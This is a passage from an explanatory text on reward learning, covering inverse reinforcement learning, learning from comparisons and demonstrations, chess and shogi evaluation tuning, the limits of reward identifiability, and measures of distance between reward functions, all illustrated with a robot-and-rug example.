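The two inequalities at the owner's door rank the wall route above the rug route and above staying. Wirth and colleagues describe IRL in general as learning from preferences of this kind, in which the demonstrated behaviour is preferred to every alternative. The maximum-entropy model also fits this description. Its odds of one path against another are the Bradley-Terry odds, so each demonstration counts as a preference for the demonstrated path over all the others at once.

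From one demonstration, the program infers many comparisons that the demonstrator never stated. It does this by making three assumptions.

One assumption of inverse reinforcement learning is that the demonstrator acted nearly as well as possible. The demonstration is treated as at least as good as any alternative, so if it is clumsy, every implied comparison with a better attempt is wrong. Someone asked to compare two clumsy attempts can still correctly say which is better.

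The program also needs a list of the alternatives, which a demonstration doesn't include. The program would treat the demonstrated route as preferred to the rug route even if the owner couldn't see the rug route from the door.

Finally, the program has to know or simulate the *dynamics*, meaning where each action leads, because it needs the features of paths that nobody took. Abbeel and Ng's method solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem for every new guess at the reward. Rawat and Rust note that the number of calculations in even one pass through such a problem can grow with the square of the number of states. Fitting a reward function to comparisons of recorded clips avoids this difficulty because it uses only the clips being compared.

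An IRL program can improve on a noisy expert, although Wirth and colleagues conclude that it can't improve on the expert because it can't get feedback on new attempts. The owner with $\beta = 0.5$ sometimes crosses the rug, but a robot that optimises the inferred reward would take the better route every time. If the demonstrations are also ranked, a program can outperform the demonstrators by a wider margin. But the robot can't learn from demonstrations alone that the owner would have liked a third route even better.

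### Matching experts' moves in board games

Two of the three assumptions hold automatically in board games, since the rules specify the legal moves and the position each one leads to. This may be why game programmers were using the approach (Buro's "move adaptation") well before IRL had a name. They learned an evaluation function instead of a reward function.

Neurogammon, the backgammon program Tesauro wrote before TD-Gammon, learned from 400 games in which he played both sides. The training treated his move in each position as the best one. Six neural networks chose moves at different stages of the game, and a seventh made the doubling decisions. The program won the first Computer Olympiad in 1989.

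A chess program that learns from weaker players' moves should itself be weaker. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, hoped to use this to build opponents suited to beginners and club players. They took a position every five moves from games by players rated about 1000, 1200, 1400 and 1600, and recorded the move played as better than each of the roughly 29 alternatives. They then fitted 332 weights for TSCP, a simple chess program, using a ranking support vector machine, the method Wirth and Fürnkranz later used on annotations.

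The version trained on the 1600 players scored only 54% in 300 games against the version trained on the 1000 players, whereas a player rated 600 points above another should score about 97%. TSCP with its original weights beat all four versions. On an internet chess server, only the version trained on the weakest players was reliably worse than the rest. Beginners probably differ from club players mostly in how many oversights they make. Oversights vary from game to game, so they tend to cancel out in the fit, and an engine that looks even a few moves ahead won't repeat many of them. The fit did capture some differences in judgement. For example, the weights for placing rooks on open files rose steadily with the players' ratings.

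All four versions valued a queen at little more than five pawns, when the usual figure is nine. Paulsen and Fürnkranz guess that having a queen decides fewer games among weak players, who often blunder even after winning one. But the program learned from moves, not from results, so the fitting method's tendency toward small weights may be a better explanation. A modest value is enough to make giving the queen away look bad, and only positions where a player can exchange it for several smaller pieces would push the value higher.

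The great success of move matching came in shogi. Captured pieces in this game return to the board on the captor's side, so counting material is less useful than in chess and programs depend more on the rest of the evaluation. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, describe the method behind Hoki's program Bonanza. For each position $p$ in an expert game, let $d$ be the expert's move, $m$ any other legal move, and $s$ the score a short search gives to a move. The method minimises

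$$\sum_p \sum_{m \ne d} \frac{1}{1 + e^{a\,(s(p,d)\, -\, s(p,m))}}$$

Each term is close to 1 if the program scores the other move much higher than the expert's, ½ if the scores tie, and close to 0 if it scores the expert's move much higher. The sum is roughly the number of moves that the program scores above the expert's. With the value of $a$ that Hoki and Kaneko used, a term falls to 0.06 when the expert's move leads by 100 points, a little less than the value of a pawn. No term can exceed 1, so an occasional bad move by an expert has limited influence.

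The program searches every training position, finds the position at the end of the best line after each move, and adjusts the weights that apply there. It then searches again, because the best lines change with the weights. An earlier method of Tesauro's, *comparison training*, also compared the results of searches, and Tesauro reported a related use in tuning some weights of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. When Hoki and Kaneko tried comparison training on shogi, the piece values eventually kept growing while their ratios stayed the same. They stopped this growth, which also occurs in the maximum-entropy updates for a perfectly consistent owner, by requiring the 13 piece values to add up to 6,500.

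The largest version had more than 40 million weights, most of them for combinations of a king and two other pieces on particular squares. It trained on 4.5 million moves from 47,566 games, mostly between professionals, which gave 368 million comparisons. To prevent overfitting, the method penalised every weight apart from the piece values, and 96% of the weights ended up at zero. On new games, the program chose the expert's move 37% of the time.

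A position often has several good moves, and the program still played very well. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship with an early version of the method in 2006 and with the full method in 2013. By then no program with a conventional handmade evaluation had finished in the top five for five years. In chess, Crafty's evaluation was already well tuned, and adding 39,312 weights brought only a moderate improvement.

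Hoki and Kaneko also trained the largest version on the same number of fast games between amateurs and played the resulting programs against the version trained on expert games. The program trained on the weakest group's games won 33% of the time, and those trained on the two strongest groups' games won 42–43%. The programs that learned from stronger players did better, but here too the programs differed much less than the players, since an amateur from the weakest group would hardly ever beat a professional.

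### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A robot may have to learn from people who aren't professionals, so IRL needs a way to allow for their errors. A common approach, described in course slides from McGill University (2024), is to apply the model of noisily rational choice to the long-run value of each action. Ramachandran and Amir combine prior beliefs with evidence from the expert's actions to calculate a probability for each possible reward function, instead of choosing a single one.

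In the robot's room, we might at first think it equally likely that the owner minds the rug ($x = 4$) or doesn't ($x = 0$). With $\beta = 0.5$, an owner who minds the rug takes the wall route 81% of the time, and one who doesn't takes it 39% of the time. After one demonstration of the wall route, the probability that the owner minds the rug rises to 68%, and after three it is 90%.

A failed demonstration can also be useful. If the owner crosses the rug and says this is how *not* to do it, that rules out every reward function under which the rug route is best. It also rules out a reward of zero, under which nothing could count as a failure.

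Models of noise work less well when many people make the same mistake. If most visitors cross the rug because they don't know about the wall route, a maximum-entropy program will infer that people like the rug, because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assuming any particular pattern of errors. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a limit $\epsilon^k$ on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible. The program keeps every reward function that is consistent with all the limits:

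$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi^k) \le \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $r$. If one demonstrator is perfect, the limit is 0 and this becomes Ng and Russell's condition for behaviour from the starting point. The reward functions that remain form the *feasible reward set*, and each new demonstrator can only shrink it.

Suppose we know that the dock is worth 10 and want to infer the penalty for crossing the rug, which is actually 4. Ann crosses the rug, for a return of 5. The best possible return is 8.1, so her shortfall is 3.1, and we declare a limit of 3.5 on it. Bob waits for one move at the door and then takes the wall route. His return is 7.29, so his shortfall is 0.81, and we declare a limit of 1. If the penalty were above 4.4, Ann's shortfall would exceed her limit. If it were below 0.71, the rug route would be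 so much better than Bob's that his shortfall would exceed his limit. The penalty must therefore lie between 0.71 and 4.4. Neither demonstrator was optimal, yet the upper bound came from Ann, the worse of the two, and we could not have obtained it from an owner who always took the wall route.

Some error remains, because at a cost of 0.71 the rug route is still 0.19 better than the wall route. Kim and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this kind of error. The first is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small. The second requires only that the demonstrators together cover the possible mistakes, even if none of them is close to optimal.

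For example, if the rug cost 0.5, the wall route would fall short of the rug route by 0.4. Bob falls short of the wall route by 0.81, so his total shortfall would be 1.21. That is over his limit, so the program rejects that cost. In general, a reward function that makes the truly best policy look bad also increases the demonstrators' shortfalls. If every seriously wrong reward function puts at least one demonstrator over their limit, only nearly right ones remain. This requires limits that are close to the real shortfalls. If we had declared exactly 0.81 for Bob, the lowest possible cost would have been 0.9, where the two routes tie, and the error would have disappeared.

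A limit that is too loose only leaves more reward functions in the set, but one that is too strict can exclude the correct one. If we had set Ann's limit at 2, the penalty for the rug would have to be below 2.9, and we could not tell from the data that we had excluded the true value. The limits also need a fixed scale, because shrinking all the rewards would bring everyone within any limit. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the sum of the rewards. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results.

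Many reward functions may remain, including one that gives the same reward for everything. The program again chooses by margin, picking the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a clearly worse policy, such as acting at random.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which move the traveller from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest, and the declared limit was 0.1 for everyone. The error was how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because almost all of the demonstrators were unaware of any given portal. When each successive demonstrator instead knew more portals, until the last one knew them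 all, the error fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum entropy.

### Inferring rewards for language models

IRL would infer a function that can score answers nobody has demonstrated, whereas instruction fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the demonstrated ones. The dynamics are easy to handle, because each action just adds a token to the text. The alternatives to the demonstrated answers are harder, because they include every other text the model could have written. Instead of comparing against all of these, Kim and colleagues use the original model as the clearly worse policy and look for rewards under which the demonstrators outperform it.

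A 2026 experiment tested this on arithmetic problems that a model solves by calling up to five tools, such as "add" and "divide", in the right order. Each of five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and replaced calls to the other tools with a dummy call. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to score the calls. The experiment measured how often it scored a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake.

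It did so 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. For any given tool, four of the five demonstrators write the dummy call, so a method that rewards common behavior learns to prefer that mistake when it is trained on all five.

The experiment supports the theory about coverage, but the conditions were favourable. Each demonstrator was perfect within one area and useless outside it, while people's mistakes overlap much more. Kim and colleagues also didn't use the scores to train a model to solve the problems. A scorer that still scores the flawed answer higher a quarter of the time would leave many errors for reinforcement learning to exploit.

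## How precisely can each kind of data determine the reward?

An owner who always takes the wall route may mind the rug a little or a lot, and a thousand more demonstrations in the same room wouldn't show which. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much of this uncertainty would remain with unlimited data of each kind.

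They treat a kind of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart, and which one it returns depends on its design. Whether this matters depends on what the user wants the reward for. To find the best route through this room, a rug penalty of 1 is as good as one of 1,000, since both send the robot round by the wall. To decide how long a detour is worth taking, confusing the two would be serious. If $g$ turns a reward function into the thing the user wants, such as the best policy, the data are sufficient when

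$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one way of changing a reward function never changes the best policy. In *potential shaping*, we choose any number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, with 0 for states where the attempt ends. Each step then gains the discounted potential of the next state and loses that of the current one:

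$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the robot's room, let the potential be 10 on the rug, 9 at the first corner of the wall route, 10 at the second, and 0 at the door and the dock. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Door to rug | −4 | −4 + 9 − 0 = 5 |
| Rug to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Door to first corner | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 0 = 8.1 |
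| First corner to second | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Second corner to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

The rug route still returns 5 and the wall route 8.1. But anyone who inspected the shaped function would think the owner likes the rug and doesn't care about the dock. The potentials here are the squares' values, so the function gives a route's whole return at its first step. Christiano and colleagues suspected something similar when their learned reward worked better than the true one.

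Shaping changes the return of an $n$-step clip from $s_0$ to $s_n$ by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. For a whole attempt, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which is the same for every attempt that starts from the same state.

A second harmless change alters the rewards for a step's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose the floor is slippery, and one step in ten towards the first corner lands the robot on the rug. If a slip gives −4 and a clean step gives 0, the average reward is −0.4. A function that gives +5 for a slip and −1 for a clean step has the same average. Planning uses only the average, so both functions lead to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*, after the usual symbol for the next state.

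### What unlimited data would settle

The table gives the main results. The last column concerns the environment that the data came from.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the best actions best, so the data give only limits such as "the rug costs more than 0.09 times what the dock is worth" | Yes |
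| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole attempts | Potential shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (clips of any length) | Nothing | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
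| Noiseless comparisons of whole attempts | At least the scale, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state; nobody has worked out the full extent | Not always |

No kind of data determines the reward for a move that can't happen, and data about whole attempts or behaviour also don't determine the reward in states that no attempt can reach. The first row assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. This rules out the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell.

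A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, as the owner's occasional trips across the rug showed in maximum-entropy IRL. But *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes that demonstrations show which action is preferable in a state, not how good the state is overall. Economists had found the same limit when inferring preferences from behaviour, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to work from 2002.

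A comparison can pair clips from different states. Suppose we show the owner two one-step clips, the first of a step onto the rug and the second of a step from the first corner to the second. The true rewards are −4 and 0, so with $\beta = 1$ the owner prefers the second clip 98% of the time. Under the shaped function the rewards are 5 and 0, so the owner would prefer the second clip less than 1% of the time. Comparing clips therefore reveals shaping that demonstrations can't, provided that the owner judges only what happens in each clip and not what it leads to afterwards.

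*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about comparisons without noise. Comparisons can rank any two attempts, whereas demonstrations and corrections of the robot's behavior rank only attempts that begin in the same state. The paper proves that comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards. The proof assumes that a demonstrated attempt is at least as good as every other attempt from the same state. This assumption suits deterministic environments, because in others an expert can act perfectly and still get a bad outcome by chance.

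The proof behind the "nothing" in the table finds the reward for a step by comparing a clip of that step with an empty clip, whose return is 0. No researcher would ask for that comparison. Comparisons between equally long clips, like those of Christiano and colleagues, can't reveal a constant added to every reward. In a task that never ends, the constant is a form of potential shaping and does no harm, but in the robot's room it can do a lot of harm. If the learned reward is 2 too high for every move, a robot that waits at the door forever collects 20, while the wall route returns only 13.5. Comparing a one-step clip with a two-step clip would be enough to detect the constant, because it counts once in the shorter clip's return and nearly twice in the longer one's. Skalse and colleagues leave open how other limits on clip length would affect what comparisons can determine about the reward.

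The loss also depends on how people judge. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) reports that comparisons identify rewards better if people judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible, than if they add up the rewards. The example of the robot's room suggests why. Adding 2 to the reward for every move makes waiting the best behaviour and walking to the dock a mistake. An owner who judged by regret would therefore give different answers under the two functions, even for clips of equal length.

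### How noise reveals amounts

It seems odd that a judge who makes mistakes should reveal more than one who never does. But under the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap between two options grows, so their frequency measures the gap. If a share $p$ of the answers favour the first clip, solving the formula for the difference in returns gives

$$R_1 - R_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

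With $\beta = 1$, a choice rate of 73% means a difference of 1, and 95% means a difference of about 3. A judge who never erred would choose the better clip 100% of the time in both cases.

In practice, this works only for small differences. If two clips' returns differ by 10, the judge picks the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons, and nobody will collect enough answers to measure that rate. The difference has to be estimated from a chain of closer comparisons, in which errors add up.

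Skalse and colleagues take the noise level $\beta$ as known, for demonstrations as well as for comparisons. If it isn't, the scale of the rewards stays open, which doesn't affect the best policy. The more important assumption is that $\beta$ is the same for every pair and that nothing else influences the choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) drops it and lets the person's attention and default habits vary from pair to pair:

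$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of option $i$, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention that the person gives to the difference in value, and $\eta_{ij}$ is the effect of habit. With these terms, any values fit any choice rates. If 73% of answers favour the wall route, the left side is 1. The owner may value the wall route more by 1 and have no habit. Or the owner may value the *rug* route more by 2 and have a habit worth 3 that favours the wall route, such as choosing the clip on the left. Swapping the clips would expose this habit, but only if we assume that habits depend on position and values don't. Even without habits, if attention varies between pairs, the choice rates show which option in each pair is better but not by how much.

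### When order is not enough

Noiseless comparisons of outcomes reveal only their order, which can be too little to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose one owner of a robot values three outcomes at 0, 1 and 2, and another values them at 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the outcomes in the same way, so their comparisons are identical. The robot has to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of the best outcome and an 80% chance of the worst. The gamble is worth 0.4 to the first owner and 2 to the second, while the sure outcome is worth 1 to both, so only the second owner wants the robot to gamble.

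Because chess has no dice, a program that assumes the best reply to every move never has to average over outcomes. This is why Gomboc and colleagues could tune Crafty using only the order of the annotators' symbols. The same method could make a backgammon program choose the wrong moves, because that program has to average over dice rolls.

Researchers can recover the relative sizes of rewards from a judge who makes no mistakes. One way is to find ties. If one action earns 1 and another earns 1.9, then with a discount factor of 0.9, taking the second action once is as good as taking the first twice in a row. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards, but many environments contain no useful ties. Researchers could also ask about gambles. Suppose the judge is indifferent between the middle of three outcomes and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of the worst. The middle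 outcome's value must then be 10% of the way from the worst to the best. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility to show that choices between gambles over whole attempts determine the reward up to scale and potential shaping.

### When the environment changes

A learned reward function may produce the right behaviour but still rank other options incorrectly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned to prefer C to B. The robot correctly goes to A while A is reachable, but when A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's last choice.

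The same problem can arise with the slippery floor. The function that gives +5 for a slip and −1 for a clean step was harmless when one step in ten slipped. If a new polish makes half the steps slip, the true average is −2 but the learned one is +2, so the robot will seek out the slippery part. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. If a kind of data does not rule out redistribution, as demonstrations do not, then for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed and any value we choose, some reward function fits all the old data and gives that action that average reward in the new environment.

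This theorem requires rewards that depend on where a step lands. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution disappears, but shaping can still cause errors. For example, when the cupboard lengthens the wall route to ten moves, the owner would cross the rug. With the shaped rewards in the table, however, the robot still gets 8.1 for its first step towards the wall and only 5 for stepping onto the rug. The next step on the wall route goes from the first corner onto an unfamiliar square. If that square's potential is 0, this step would need a reward of −9 to balance the 8.1. The old data contain no such step, and if the learned function gives it a reward near 0, like most other moves, the robot will take the long way round.

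Gleave and colleagues tested transfer in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze, moved the wall and trained new policies in both versions. The table shows average returns under the true reward, and higher is better.

| Source of the reward | Original maze | Wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Exact reward labels | −5.5 | −6.3 |
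| Comparisons | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on the state | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Adversarial IRL trains a policy and a reward function together, and the reward function learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The rewards learned from labels and comparisons transferred well. The two learned by adversarial IRL failed even in the original maze, so the moved wall wasn't the cause. The policies trained alongside them did well in that maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. These rewards were probably reasonable only for the moves that their own policies made, and a new policy strayed from those moves as it learned. The evidence comes from one maze with simulated labels, and the failure may be due more to this training method than to demonstrations as such.

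### Combining several kinds of evidence

A robot's owner may demonstrate a route, push the robot aside, switch it off or tell it to keep off the rug. Jeon and colleagues model all of these with the formula for noisily rational choice. They add only a *grounding function* $\psi$, which maps each option to robot behaviour, because a sentence or a button press has no return of its own. An option may correspond to several behaviours, so the formula uses the average return $\mathbb{E}[R(\psi(c))]$ for option $c$.

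| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either attempt | That attempt |
| Physical correction | Any push | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or not | Stopping there, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Anything the person might have said | All attempts that fit the words, equally likely |
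| Praise or criticism | Either signal | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| A hand-written reward | Any reward the designer might have written | What a robot trained on it would do |
| The state of the room on arrival | Any state it could have been in | The past behaviour that could have led to it |

In the last row, a robot learns from neatly aligned shoes, which somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange. Switching the robot off is surprisingly informative. If the owner stops it at the door when it was about to cross the rug, they chose a return of 0 over a return of 9 minus the rug penalty, so the penalty is probably above 9. But an owner who meant to carry the robot round by the wall would have switched it off even if the penalty were only 1.

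Because the same formula covers every kind of data, we can combine evidence by multiplying probabilities. In the earlier example, one demonstration of the wall route left a 68% chance that the owner minds the rug. If the owner also prefers that route in a direct comparison, the chance rises to 82%.

Multiplying probabilities helps with chance errors, but a second kind of data can also reduce the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data of the first kind. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens whenever each kind distinguishes some rewards that the other can't. For example, exact action values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while exact returns of whole attempts rule out redistribution but not all shaping. But most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

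Suppose the dock in the robot's room is worth 10, and we watch a perfectly rational owner choose routes as we move the furniture. When the wall route takes three moves, the owner chooses it, and we learn only that the rug penalty is at least 0.9. The owner still chooses it when it takes seven moves, for a return of 5.3, so the penalty must be at least 3.7. At eight moves the wall route returns 4.8 and the owner crosses the rug, so the penalty is at most 4.2. Two well-chosen layouts are therefore enough to place the true penalty of 4 between 3.7 and 4.2.

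### Choosing for the worst case

Often there is no second room, and the robot has to act on what it knows. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true one. They propose choosing whatever does least badly under the least favourable reward in the set:

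$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal R} L(r, x)$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible reward set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning, $x$ is a policy and the loss is the best possible return minus the policy's return.

Ann and Bob's demonstrations left a rug penalty between 0.71 and 4.4. Suppose the wall route now takes six moves and returns 5.9. If the robot goes round and the penalty is really 0.71, it loses 2.4 compared with crossing. If it crosses and the penalty is really 4.4, it loses 1.3 compared with going round. Crossing is the robust choice of the two because its worst loss is smaller. (A robot that crosses at random 65% of the time can lower its worst expected loss to 0.84.) The true penalty is 4, so crossing actually loses 0.9 compared with going round. The method limits the loss to 1.3 but doesn't guarantee the best decision.

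That figure measures how inadequate the data are for this purpose. If it is too high, the user should collect more feedback before letting the robot act. Lazzati and Metelli define it for planning and several other uses, but their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles only one, estimating how much better one policy is than another.

In one example, a simulated driver, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road. Using six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL bounded the difference in value between two policies between −0.62 and 1.02. Its estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39, so Rob-ReL's estimate was quite close, but the range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

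A method could give less weight to extreme rewards and use the centre of the feasible set, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) does to generalize an expert's behaviour to new situations. In the six-move room, the middle of the range is a penalty of about 2.6, so the robot would again cross the rug. Using the central reward gives a definite answer but doesn't limit the loss.

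### Measuring the distance between rewards

To test a learning method, researchers need to measure how far a learned reward is from the true one. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward produces a large difference without changing behaviour, and a tiny reward is almost equal to its negative even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. Researchers can instead train a policy on the learned reward and check its return, but this is slow, and a low return could come from either a bad reward or bad training.

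Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes any potential shaping. It replaces each reward by

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for every move out of $s$ by 3, it also lowers the average reward for moves out of $s$ by 3, and subtracting that average cancels the change. The term for $s'$ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions, which ignores scale, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

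One test used two rewards for a small grid with a cliff along one side. Both lead to the same route when the robot always moves in the chosen direction, so training policies under those conditions would have suggested the rewards were equivalent. When the robot can slip, one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to walk further from the edge. EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards.

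A small EPIC distance guarantees that a policy trained on one reward does nearly as well as possible on the other, even under new dynamics, as long as the moves used to calculate it cover those the policies will make. Gleave and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by building a reward for their maze that was correct everywhere except near a "mirage", which gave more reward than the goal. The distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on moves from an expert, who never went near the mirage, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random moves. Policies trained on this reward did about as badly as those trained on the reward from adversarial IRL.

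EPIC also scores moves between randomly paired states, many of them impossible. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue that a learned reward is likely to be arbitrary for impossible moves, such as a household robot teleporting across the room. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to compare rewards only on moves that are possible or nearly so. In a simulated arm task, a reward learned from comparisons produced a much worse policy than one learned from exact labels, with returns of 33 and 82. EPIC nevertheless rated the first reward slightly closer to the true one (a distance of 0.165 against 0.182), whereas DARD ranked them correctly (0.064 against 0.050). However, DARD assumes the dynamics won't change. It is also unreliable when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because small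 errors in the learned function then dominate the comparison.

Neither measure removes redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do, and prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. In 49,152 pairs of rewards from small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a larger task with continuous movement, sampling errors inflated the estimates. The estimated distance between the true reward and a version changed only by shaping was 0.90 instead of 0, although the rewards were still in the expected order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025)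 addresses how to measure distance from only a small sample of the possible moves.

All these measures compare one reward function with another, and the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since those in a large cluster are more likely to be right. But methods that share a mistaken assumption about how people choose could also learn similar rewards.

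## What goes wrong when people do not label or act as the model assumes?

Each learning method relies on assumptions about how people produce the data. Methods that use comparisons usually assume that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip and makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the totals grows. Methods that use grades assume that the judge keeps to one standard and that the graded items are a fair sample. The virtual dog's trainers did not keep to one standard, and chess positions are not a fair sample if annotators skip the obvious ones. Methods that use demonstrations assume that the person acts almost as well as possible, discounts the future at a known rate and knows where each action leads. Nearly all the methods also assume that judges see everything that matters and that one reward function fits every judge.

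Even correct assumptions about how people label or act leave some ambiguity about the reward or value function. If the assumptions are wrong, collecting more data can make the program more confident in the wrong function.

### Do people judge the reward or the decision?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of what people look for in a clip. Under the *partial-return* account, which Christiano and colleagues used, people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Under the *regret* account, they prefer the clip whose actions fall less far short of the best possible:

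$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ there and then following that policy. Negative regret replaces the total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The two accounts can predict opposite preferences about a single move. Suppose the cupboard has lengthened the wall route to ten moves, so the robot's best plan is to cross the rug for a return of 5. One clip shows the robot stepping onto the rug, and the other shows it waiting at the door for one move. Stepping onto the rug earns −4 but has no regret. Waiting earns 0 but delays the best plan, which reduces its return to 4.5, so the regret is 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, an owner who judges by partial return prefers the waiting clip 98% of the time, while one who judges by regret prefers the rug clip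 62% of the time.

Knox and colleagues compare two driving clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has collected more reward, but few people would prefer its driving. The accounts also differ when the outcome depends on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high partial return even if it was a bad decision.

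To test whether partial return or regret better predicts people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The prediction loss was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers people actually gave. Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

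With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, reward functions fitted under the regret account led to near-optimal driving more often than those fitted under the partial-return account. With larger sets, both kinds always did. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to help the partial-return method. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving.

Learning a reward function under the regret account requires finding the best policy for each reward function considered. This takes a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues approximated the best policy from a collection of policies computed in advance. The account also assumes that judges can recognise the best behaviour. This weakens one of the main reasons for using comparisons, which is that people can often judge tasks they can't perform.

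### Mistaking advantage for reward

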